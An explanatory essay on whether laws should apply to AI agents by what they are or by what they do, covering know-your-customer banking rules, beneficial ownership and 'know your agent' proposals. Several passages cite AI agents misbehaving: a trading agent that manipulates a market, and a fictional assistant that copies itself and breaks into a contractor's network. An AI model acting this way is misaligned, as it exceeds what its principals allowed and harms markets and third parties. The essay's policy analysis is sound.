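# Category-based and function-based rules for governing autonomous AI agents

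## What a rule attaches to, and what an AI agent is

Lawmakers and companies have two broad ways of deciding whom a rule covers. A category-based rule applies because of what kind of thing the actor is, such as a human being, a company or a piece of software. A law that gives the vote to adult citizens is one example. A function-based rule applies because of what the actor does or can do. Speed limits are function-based because they cover every car on the road, no matter who or what is driving. For most of legal history the choice made little practical difference, because nearly everything that signed a contract or moved money was a human being or an organisation of human beings. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now open accounts, agree contracts and pay bills, so the two kinds of rule lead to different results more often than they used to.

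### The parts of a rule

*The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) breaks rules into parts using a scheme that Crawford and Ostrom introduced in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). One of its worked examples is a rule adapted from regulations that protect New York City's water supply. The rule is roughly that the owners of all existing wastewater treatment plants must send the Department an operations and maintenance plan within a year of the regulations taking effect, unless a plant has an exception. If an owner fails to do so, the Department will suspend the plant's licence.

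Their scheme has six components, but this section divides a rule into four parts. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, here the ownership of a plant that already existed when the regulations took effect. The addressee is the person or company that must obey the rule and is penalized for disobeying it, here the owner. The duty is to send the plan. Proof, which the scheme does not list separately, is whatever the Department relies on to establish that somebody owns a plant.

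Lawyers have long distinguished trigger from proof. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, called them operative facts and evidential facts. An operative fact changes the legal position, while an evidential fact only gives grounds for inferring another fact. His example is a written contract that one party hands to the other in January. Handing it over helps create the obligation. When a court looks at the same document months later, the paper is only evidence of what happened in January. Similarly, when a customer shows a passport at a bank, the operative fact is being a certain human being, and the passport is evidence of it. Software can hold a scan of the passport without being that human being, so the distinction between trigger and proof matters a great deal for AI agents.

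Hohfeld also shows how easily a category can become part of a rule's trigger. His list of the operative facts behind a contract between A and B begins with the fact that "each of the parties is a human being" and goes on to their ages, the offer and the acceptance. Companies also made contracts in 1913, so he was describing a contract between two individuals, not all of contract law. But he lists a fact about what the parties are alongside two facts about what they did, without comment. Drafters often combine the two kinds of fact in the same way when they begin a sentence with "a person who".

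### What the actor is, and what it does

A rule is category-based if its result changes when the actor changes but the conduct stays the same. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". The rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits bears and pigs. It is category-based because it would exclude a noisy dog but admit an equally noisy pig. A ban on animals that disturb the diners would handle all of these cases better, but enforcing it would require someone to watch how the animals behave.

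Schauer argues that every rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it, and that the two never fit perfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is justified by the idea that only responsible drivers should drive, yet it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Age is a proxy here, used because it is easier to check than responsibility, and the category of "person" has often been a proxy too. For Schauer, a generalisation counts as a rule only to the extent that officials follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. He adds, with some hesitation, that an official who lets in a guide dog despite a no-dogs rule seems to claim less authority than one who stretches the rule's words to keep out a bear. Applying a duty written for persons to software is like keeping out the bear, because somebody has to extend the duty beyond its words.

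How often that happens depends on the rule's robustness, meaning its ability to keep serving its purpose without being rewritten when the actors it governs change.

"Function" can refer to an actor's activity, such as moving other people's money or giving investment advice. It can also refer to capability, meaning what the actor could do, even if it never does it. A rule about AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon is based on capability, so it can apply before anybody has asked a model for such help. Some safety policies contain a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards or stop.

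Capabilities are usually harder to observe than activities, so drafters use proxies for them too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed that September. The bill covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million). This threshold was a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research showed that danger begins there. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies in general, which they note the law uses all the time, but they argue that this one tracks capability badly.

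A single rule can mix category and function. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a statute that would cover any developer that has trained at least one model above the 10^26 threshold. It would regulate the company's conduct as a whole, including its internal governance and its precautions against sabotage by staff. The trigger is a proxy for what a model can do, but the rule applies to a company. Function-based rules very often work this way because someone has to be able to pay the penalty, so the labels "category-based" and "function-based" describe only what triggers a rule.

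In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) criticise the European Union's AI Act for classifying systems by what they do and neglecting what they are. They say a companion robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that suggests videos both fall in the Act's "limited risk" tier, although the two need quite different governance. They want regulators to decide first what kind of entity a system is. But the measures they propose for this include the share of decisions a system makes without human oversight, how often and how long it interacts with people, and how far ahead it plans, and most of these describe what a system does or can do. Their robot example is a good argument for treating relationships with people as one of the functions that trigger a rule, but a weaker one for going back to categories.

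### Three distinctions that look similar

The distinction between category-based and function-based rules is separate from the one between precise rules and open standards, though people often confuse them. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the second distinction on timing. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's content is set afterwards by whoever judges the case. A police officer may enforce a precise limit of fifty-five miles an hour or, in Schauer's contrasting case, an open instruction to "ensure safe driving", and both are function-based.

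Technology neutrality is roughly the idea that law should not pick technological winners and losers (Thompson, 2012, *The Neutralization of Harmony*), but Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that people use the phrase in several different senses. A law that requires a human witness for a will, whether on paper or on screen, is technology-neutral but still category-based, because the witness must be human. A ban on advertising by fax applies to anyone who sends the fax but singles out one technology.

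The last pair, entity-based and activity-based regulation, comes from finance. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) call a measure activity-based if it constrains a single activity, such as operational standards for payments that ignore the provider's other business, and entity-based if it constrains a combination of activities inside one firm, such as minimum capital requirements for banks. In AI policy, Ball and Ramakrishnan use "entity-based" for regulation triggered by the kind of company involved, such as a large AI developer, rather than by a single product or activity. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Spending is something a company does, so a rule can be both entity-based and function-based.

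### Agents, principals and persons

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model, pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other programs, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, with limited human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of such products, uses four tests to define an agent. The software must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must break a high-level objective into steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without help. It must be able to change things outside the conversation, and it must cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. In the index, words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

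All four tests concern what the software can do. A rule that names "AI agents" is still category-based, because it does not cover a human clerk who does identical work. But an official applying the rule has to examine the software's abilities and cannot simply ask for a document.

Thirty products passed these tests, along with others for impact and availability, at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five worked mainly through a web browser or directly on the user's device, and thirteen automated tasks inside businesses. Their independence varied widely. Staufer and colleagues grade it by the user's role, from directing every step (level 1) to only watching (level 5). Some of the business agents started work when an email arrived, with no human involved until the task was over. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for the user's approval at a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet,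 a browser agent, went ahead once it had its instructions. The range of work agents do has kept growing through 2026. Ning and Ding describe agents that write software, serve customers, negotiate contracts and manage investment portfolios, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses agents that hire people for small jobs.

In law, the word "agent" already meant someone who acts for another, the principal. Such an agent can bind the principal within the authority given and owes the principal loyalty. When the agent is software, the principal is the person or company it acts for. There is also a developer, who builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, who puts it to use. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls the developer a third person in the room, absent from ordinary agency, who sets the agent's scope and abilities.

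The same party may hold more than one role, and a role may be shared. HubSpot, a business software company, offers agents that run only on OpenAI's models and that customers configure themselves. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and that customers cannot inspect the underlying model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) generally treats the deployer as the principal, bound by what the agent does within its configured scope. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the literature, reports a different approach, in which the principal is whoever supervises the agent and can directly control its actions, so the developer and deployer may both be principals.

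Principals, developers and deployers are persons in the legal sense. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, owe money, and sue or be sued in its own name. Ning and Ding observe that Western law sorts everything into persons and things, and treats software as a thing. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood.

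### A bakery buys flour

Suppose a bakery with six employees trades as a limited company. Its owner subscribes to an agent from a software firm, which runs it on a large AI developer's model, and types one instruction: open a payment account for supplies, find cheaper flour, agree terms for a year and keep the invoices paid, up to $2,000 a month. The bakery is a legal person and is both principal and deployer. The owner is a natural person. A mandate is a recorded, checkable statement of what a principal has allowed an agent to do, and the typed instruction is a crude one. A computer can easily check the $2,000 limit, but "cheaper" is harder to check.

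On Monday the agent fills in a payment company's application form. This brings in know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require financial firms to identify their customers and check that identity. The payment company is the addressee, and the trigger is an activity, taking on a customer. But the rules require the company to establish a person's identity, and the agent filling in the form is not a person.

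On Wednesday the agent agrees on a price and a delivery schedule with a flour mill's sales system. Nobody at the bakery reads the terms. The rules that now apply are those on forming a contract, which cover offer, acceptance and the intention to be bound. Some legislation deals with software directly, such as section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States, which covers "electronic agents".

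At the end of the month, the mill sends its invoice and the agent pays it from the new account. How payment law treats the payment depends on whether the payer authorised it. The owner agreed to this general kind of spending a month ago but has never seen this invoice.

Most of these difficulties disappear when a human bookkeeper runs the same errands. She has a passport, she can read the mill's terms and mean to accept them, and she can ask in person if the invoice looks odd.

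## What the category of person has stood in for

The rules are easier for the human bookkeeper to work under than for the agent because drafters wrote them with someone like her in mind. She is one individual, she will be the same individual next year, and she has savings to lose if she cheats. Drafters who wrote "a person" could assume all of this without listing it.

### Vehicles in the park

Schauer, who set out his account of rules at length in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes two ways for officials to handle a case where following a rule's words would not serve its purpose. They can decide each case by the purpose, which makes the rule a rule of thumb, or they can follow the words regardless. Schauer treats these as two ends of a scale. Somewhere between them is an official who will depart from a rule but counts the value of having rules as a reason not to. He also warns that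 a rule that fits its purpose perfectly at first may fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when drafting it.

The most famous example in this debate is a rule against vehicles in a park, which the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made up in 1958. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reviews the argument that followed. Hart held that every rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as a bicycle, where a judge has to consider what the law ought to be. Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied with the example of a working military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could say whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. He added the example of a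 railway station that forbids sleeping to keep homeless people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train breaks that rule.

Schauer prefers the station example, because whether someone is asleep is a physical fact, while a truck on a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle. He also thinks Fuller misread his own truck example, which is puzzling only because the truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead, nobody would have thought of the rule. So the rule's words have a meaning before anyone considers its purpose, and officials then have to decide how far to follow those words.

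"Person" works in the same way. Take a rule that no person may manipulate the price of a share. Trading software plainly isn't a person in ordinary speech, so it isn't a doubtful case like the bicycle, but the purpose of the rule plainly covers what the software does. The firm that runs the software is a person, but that may not solve the problem. *Hard AI Crime* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) describes a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it, so that neither the software nor any human being can legitimately be punished.

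Checking every case against a rule's purpose is expensive. Kaplow argues that precise rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret before they act and for courts to interpret afterwards. People also follow a rule more closely when they can easily work out what it requires. "Person" is a very cheap test to apply, and a bank that handles millions of applications saves a little on each one. But if lawmakers have to rewrite the rule whenever a new kind of actor appears, they pay the drafting cost again. They could use a standard instead, or they could write a more detailed rule, since Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from whether the law's content is set before or after people act. For example, a bank could replace "no software" with "no software except registered programs that only read balances". The new rule would still be fixed in advance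 and would shut out fewer harmless users, but it would cost more to write and to check.

### What came with the word

The six most relevant properties that came with the category "natural person" are being unique, keeping the same identity over time, owning things, fearing punishment, working at a limited speed, and acting with intent.

An agent lacks the first two unless somebody supplies them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the door about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one actor or eighteen. The story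 is fiction, but the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 could already direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. A limit of one free trial per customer, or one comment per resident in a public consultation, depends on customers and residents being unable to copy themselves.

Companies have no bodies either, and a public register gives them a lasting identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses a similar scheme for agents, in which each would have a non-transferable registration that carried its reputation. An agent that broke the rules would lose its registration, and with it access to the most desirable models and to any system that deals only with registered agents. The paper compares this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. The penalty would work only if getting a new registration were slow or expensive.

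The bakery's agent can spend $2,000 a month but has no assets of its own, so anyone it harms has to seek compensation from the bakery or the software firm. Arbel and colleagues propose to change this with "algorithmic corporations", companies that humans would own and AIs would run, and that could hold property and go to court in their own names. They think the threat of losing these assets might also influence an agent much as a fine influences a person, because an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. This may be the only available imitation of the fear of punishment, since an agent has no body to punish and can duplicate its information elsewhere, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes.

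Many rules also depend, almost always implicitly, on people being slow. A public office can promise to answer every complaint because each one takes a person an evening to write. An agent can write thousands in that time. An agent can imitate human slowness too, but only if its developers choose to build in a speed limit.

The law uses intention both to predict what somebody will do next and to justify blame. An agent has something close enough to intention for prediction, because it pursues a goal and keeps trying when a step fails. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists intent, along with legal personhood, capacity and knowledge, among the things an agent traditionally lacks for criminal responsibility. A rule that uses intention to predict conduct may therefore apply to agents even where a rule that uses it to assign blame does not.

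### A bank that blocks software

A rule based on a proxy can fail even if its wording stays the same. Some banks blocked agents in 2026, but the following example is invented. A bank wants to stop fraud, which it can't see directly, so it blocks every login by software. In the first year, software attempts 100 logins, 95 by thieves with stolen passwords and five by customers with budgeting programs. A few years later, many customers have agents, and software attempts 3,000 logins, of which 150 (5%) are fraudulent.

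The share of blocks that are correct has fallen from 95% (95 of 100) to 5% (150 of 3,000). Fraud has grown by a little over half, while honest software logins have grown from 5 to 2,850. A manager who counts only the frauds stopped would think the rule was working better than before.

The 5% figure doesn't prove that the bank should drop the rule, because a fraud and a wrongly blocked login don't cost the same. Blocking beats letting everything through as long as

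(frauds stopped × cost of a fraud) > (honest logins blocked × cost of a wrong block).

In the first year, the rule was worth keeping unless a wrong block cost at least nineteen times as much as a fraud, since 95/5 = 19. Later, with 2,850 wrong blocks for 150 frauds, the rule is worth keeping only if a fraud costs more than nineteen times as much as a wrong block. If a fraud costs $2,000 and a wrong block costs $50 in staff time, the bank should still keep the rule. If annoyed customers start to leave and the cost of a wrong block rises to $200, the bank should drop it.

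### Where being human is the point

Some categories can't drift this way because they aren't proxies. A program that knew more about the candidates than any voter did would still have no claim to a vote, because an election exists so that the people who live under a government can choose it. If the purpose of a jury is to have fellow citizens judge the case, a program that predicted verdicts perfectly couldn't replace one either. Unlike the requirement that a voter be human, the minimum voting age is a proxy, standing in for maturity. One way to find rules whose category isn't a proxy is to ask whether they ought to exclude even an agent with all six properties. Schauer confines his account to rules with a justification behind them, whereas in voting and jury service the category is itself part of the justification.

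Human authorship in copyright is less clear-cut. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named a program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The judges noted that the Copyright Act assumes authors can own property, have lifespans and heirs, sign documents, live somewhere and form intentions. That list closely matches what "person" has stood in for. But the judges said that no single item was necessary for authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, could be authors even though the law barred them from owning property. The judges concluded that the Act, read as a whole, requires an author to be human.

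Under the ruling, a person who makes a picture with the help of AI can still be its author. The court did not decide how much help is too much, because Thaler had named the machine as the only author. Companies can hold an author's rights in what their employees create, but the Act says only that they are "considered the author", which the judges took to mean that the work first had a human author.

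On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's decision stands. The Court remains free to consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

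Even so, this rule does contain a proxy. Copyright rewards authors to encourage new work for the public's benefit, and the judges remarked that machines "do not respond to economic incentives". On that reasoning, "human" stands in for "someone whom a reward can motivate". The judges accepted that people might one day build creative machines that do respond, and left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office. So the statute's meaning fixes the category, but as policy it could go out of date like the bank's rule.

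### The argument for function-based rules

There is a general argument for replacing a category that is only a proxy. Rules are meant to produce effects, such as fewer frauds or crashes, and these depend on what is done rather than who does it. AI agents do many of the same things as people, so a rule should apply to whatever does those things.

Financial regulators call a version of this "same activity, same regulation". In slides from 2021, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, lists an industry association and the European Commission among its supporters. The slides give two reasons for the principle: to keep competition fair between banks and technology companies, and to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves to whichever kind of firm has the lightest rules.

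The first premise holds for most commercial rules, but not for voting or jury service. The third holds for opening accounts, agreeing to terms and paying bills. The second is the most open to doubt, and some of the doubt comes from finance. BIS's *Fintech regulation* (2021) argues that regulators should rely more on entity-based rules, for instance to govern competition by large technology companies. The same payment service can affect a market differently depending on what else its owner controls.

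Deterrence is a bigger difficulty. A manipulated share price misleads investors equally whoever manipulated it, but the effects of a rule against manipulation depend on how the actor responds to the threat of a penalty. In the economist Gary Becker's classic model, which *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises, a rational actor complies when the expected penalty is greater than the expected benefit of breaking the rule. If inspectors catch one offence in ten, a $5,000 fine should deter any offence worth less than $500. People don't always behave this way. When daycare centres in one study began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, because they treated the fine as a price.

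Nerantzi and Sartor think the model suits advanced AI. They argue that an agent cannot deserve blame, but that a penalty can still deter it because it takes the penalty into account when choosing how to act. Experiments so far give this little support. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and, in one version, can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of AI players by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The penalties may have failed in the AI games because they fell more heavily on players who contributed more. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town did not change the sanctioned agent's behaviour. However, they tested only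 one model, used a prompt to set up the main offender, and had helped design the system they were testing as an alternative. How an agent would respond to losing real money or computing power is still unknown.

Copying would cause problems even if agents responded perfectly to penalties. Arbel and colleagues point out that penalizing one AI does nothing to deter another. A reckless driver who loses their licence has to stop driving, but when a regulator bans one copy of a reckless agent, the other copies keep working. Copying can also change the effects of an act. Ten thousand human traders will usually disagree about when to sell, but ten thousand copies of one trading program may all sell in the same second.

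So the second premise needs repair. Drafters can count effects across all the copies that work for one principal, for example by capping complaints per household rather than per sender, and they can address the rule to someone a penalty will deter. Such a rule still has a function-based trigger, but it relies on what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a link from each AI action to some human principal. It therefore still uses the category of person to determine whom it binds.

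Function-based rules need proxies as well. The invented bank doesn't get better at detecting fraud when it stops checking whether a login comes from software. It might instead block any session that adds a new payee and sends them most of the balance within ten minutes. This would allow agents that only check balances or pay familiar bills, and it would stop human thieves, whom the old rule missed. It would also block a customer paying the deposit on a house, and a thief who learned about the time limit would wait until it had passed. The bank would have to keep revising this rule too, but in response to changes in how thieves steal rather than in the software its honest customers use.

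## Know-your-customer rules and the identity of the customer

A US bank that opens an account for the bakery must follow 31 CFR 1020.220. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, issued this regulation jointly with the banking regulators under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Its trigger combines a function (opening an account) with a category (the customer must be a "person").

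### What a bank has to check

The bank first has to work out who its customer is. FindLaw's *Definitions* generally defines a customer as "a person that opens a new account". If the account is for a child, or for a group that isn't a legal person, such as a civic club, the customer is the individual who opens it. Someone who already has an account isn't treated as a new customer if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. Under *31 CFR 1020.100 Definitions*, one-off services such as cashing a check or sending a wire transfer don't create an account.

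The *General definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, define "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, several other kinds of group, and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI agent is none of these today. But the last phrase depends on other law, so if a state made agents legal persons, they might become "persons" under this definition without FinCEN amending it. Idaho and Utah have instead barred legal personhood for AI.

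The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires the bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before opening the account. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number instead. Within a reasonable time afterwards, the bank must verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, such as a driver's licence or a company's articles of incorporation, or other sources, such as a credit bureau's records. The amount of checking needed depends on the risk. In FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, regulators' staff suggest that a bank opening savings accounts in an elementary school could ask a teacher to confirm who a student is.

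When the customer is a company, the bank verifies the company. The bank has to look into the people who can sign for the account only if it can't verify the company any other way.

### The people behind a company

Articles of incorporation prove little more than that a company exists. FinCEN explained in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) that banks did not have to know who owned or controlled their corporate customers, which let criminals use the financial system anonymously. It therefore required banks to also identify each company's "beneficial owners", the people who own or control it.

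The eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* contains two tests. Under the ownership test, the bank identifies every individual who owns at least 25% of the company. Under the control test, it identifies one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive. If five equal partners own 20% each, the bank may find nobody under the ownership test, but it must still identify one person under the control test. According to the examiners' instructions in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the bank identifies between one and five people for each company.

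The individual who opens the account usually gives the bank these names and certifies them to the best of their knowledge. The bank must then verify that each named person is real, but it may rely on the company's statement that these are the right people unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it.

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, applies from July 10, 2027 and is stricter than the American rules about people who act for a customer. A European bank must identify anyone who claims to act for a customer and check that they have the authority to do so, whereas an American bank looks at signatories only as a last resort. If a European bank can find no beneficial owner, it must record this and identify all of the company's senior managers. The duty to check representatives also covers "persons", so a European bank would have to identify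 an employee who acts for the bakery, but the regulation has no matching instruction for software that does the same job.

### Three agents

The American rule mostly works for the bakery's agent. The closest human comparison is somebody with a power of attorney who opens an account for another competent adult. Regulators' staff decided in 2004 that such a person is "merely an agent" and that the customer is the account's named owner. They had human agents in mind, but their reasoning depends on whose account it is, so it applies easily to software. The customer is therefore the bakery, whoever or whatever fills in the form. However, an individual has to certify the names of the beneficial owners, so the agent can fill in most of the application but the bakery's owner must complete that step.

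Once the account is open, the rule requires little checking of who uses it. If the owner replaces the agent with another company's product, nobody has opened a new account, so the bank has nothing to check. The checks are lighter if the payment company is a money transmitter rather than a bank. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) notes that transmitters don't need a full identification program. They still need some procedures for verifying customers, and must collect specific details for transfers above $3,000. The bakery's agent has a limit of $2,000 a month, so it would never make a transfer that large.

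An agent can have a crypto wallet that no firm opened for it. A wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate by itself, and whoever holds the private key can spend the contents. Because there is no bank or account, the identification rule doesn't require anyone to ask whose wallet it is.

Regulators propose to leave much of this gap open for stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar. Under FinCEN's proposal, no one would become an issuer's customer just by holding its stablecoins or by transferring them through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The agencies argue that issuers don't receive the information needed to identify people in these transfers. They say a duty to identify every user in the world would be "nearly impossible" to carry out and might cripple the industry.

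Getting dollars is harder for an agent, because redeeming stablecoins directly with the issuer could create an account, and the issuer would then need a person to identify. But an agent that buys computing power from a seller who accepts stablecoins may never need dollars.

The third agent runs a company that has no active human member. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already makes this possible. A person sets up a limited liability company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act on the output of a piece of software, and then withdraws. The company still exists and can own property and sign contracts, and the software controls it in practice, although no legislature has made software a legal person. The argument is contested. The uniform statute that many states have adopted dissolves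 a company after 90 days without members, so in those states the plan works only if the operating agreement can override that provision.

If Bayern is right, such a company could probably pass the basic identification check, since it is a legal person with formation papers, though it would need a taxpayer number and a physical address. No individual would meet the ownership test, which is allowed. But an honest application would fail the control test, because no individual runs the company.

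A dishonest application might succeed if the company paid somebody to take the title of manager and sign the form. The bank could then satisfy the rule by relying on a genuine passport and a complete certification, without learning that software made every decision. A founder who opened the account and later withdrew from running the company wouldn't need to lie on the form. Criminals used front men long before AI, and a front man at least gives investigators somebody to question.

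### Proposals to "know your agent"

Because the identification rule covers so little about who uses an account, some companies want to add a check on the software itself. At a conference in September, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

Gorelov gives a fuller list of checks in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*. The bank would verify the agent's identity, origin and owner, and the permissions and transaction limits that the customer has agreed to. It would also assess the agent's risks, keep its decisions traceable and monitor it for as long as it had access. In practice, the bank would have to record the software version, because an update can change an agent's behaviour while its name and owner stay the same.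 Even recording the version has limits, because an agent can give different answers to the same prompt, according to an International Monetary Fund note that Gordon cites.

The promoters have money at stake. In September, Ant's international payments company began working with Mastercard and Visa on a common way to recognise trusted agents, through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. Card networks earn fees on payments, and the consultancy McKinsey estimates that agents could handle up to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. Gorelov works at Klaros Group, which advises the kind of financial companies that would have to set up the new programs. These interests give the promoters a reason to prefer checks that let more agents pay over checks that turn many away, though they don't make the idea wrong.

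Anti-fraud systems flag departures from normal human behaviour, so a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious even when an agent is doing what its owner wanted. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that try to solve this problem.

In the first, which handles live payments, an agent starts the payment of an invoice that the buyer has approved. Billtrust, a payments software company, uses a Visa protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and another company, BILL, completes the payment. The second involves Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could ask to exchange currency. A Kinexys agent checked its identity and authority, compared each request with a digitally signed mandate, and then made the trade, refused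 it or passed it to a person.

These pilots show that a firm can recognise an agent and hold it to limits when it already knows the agent's owner. That would help in the bakery case. The pilots are a much weaker test of the other two cases, because an established company backed the agent in both pilots. Daly also considers them far from a system in which agents choose suppliers, negotiate and pay without help. And if nobody owns an agent, Bian's second question has no answer. Firms that use know-your-agent checks still need to search for a person.

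### What changed in the United States in 2026

The stablecoin proposal, published on June 22, would make the human behind an agent somewhat easier to find. Stablecoin issuers currently follow the lighter rules for money transmitters. Under the proposal, they would need identification programs much like a bank's, which collect a customer's name, address and identification number. A rented virtual office would not count as a company's address, so a company that consists of software might have trouble providing one. But many issuers deal directly with only a few large firms, such as crypto exchanges, which supply the tokens to the public. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the rule would cover about 50 issuers at first, and expects a final version in 2027, with another 12 months to comply.

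The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), President Trump's executive order of May 19, gave the Treasury 90 days to propose stronger checks on customers and their owners. For identification programs, it required officials only to "consider" changes within 180 days. The order mainly addresses cross-border crime and immigrants without legal status, and it doesn't mention software. On its own, it didn't change how easy it is to find the people behind agents.

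FinCEN issued its proposal under the order on November 17, three months after the deadline. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), it would specify what a bank must collect about each beneficial owner and confirm that the bank may ask for more. That should help when a company opens its first account. But the proposal would also write into the regulation an existing exemption, under which banks don't have to identify the owners again each time the same company opens another account. If the founder of a memberless company withdrew after the first account was opened, opening a second would not by itself require the bank to check the company's ownership again. Comments close on January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

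FinCEN's August rule makes it harder to find the people behind a company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies, and the Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule on August 11 that permanently exempts US companies and US persons from reporting. The department will also delete what US persons have already filed. The exemption dates from an interim rule of March 2025, which the final rule largely adopts, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), so the deletion may be the bigger loss for investigators. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion, according to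 Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers, because a separate regulation sets the ownership and control tests. Without the reports to FinCEN, the bank's own records matter more. A US company that keeps its money in its own crypto wallet and never opens a bank account can now avoid telling either FinCEN or a bank which person is behind it. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported that in November FinCEN also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect more identifying information on cross-border transfers and to include cryptocurrency.

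### Someone to hold to account

The best argument for keeping the category of person in these rules is that the rules exist to find someone who can be held to account. Investigators need a person to question, prosecutors need one to charge, and victims need one to sue. An agent, which has no assets of its own, can't fill any of these roles. It may also no longer exist when investigators look for it, whereas the bank must keep the bakery's identifying details for five years after the account closes.

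The treatment of companies supports this argument. A bank has to identify a human being behind a company, even though the company is a legal person, because a company can be an empty shell. If a legislature gave agents legal personality, regulators would have the same reason to look for the people behind them. "Person" is still a proxy, and although it fits the rule's purpose well for now, the rule would need review if agents could one day answer for their own conduct.

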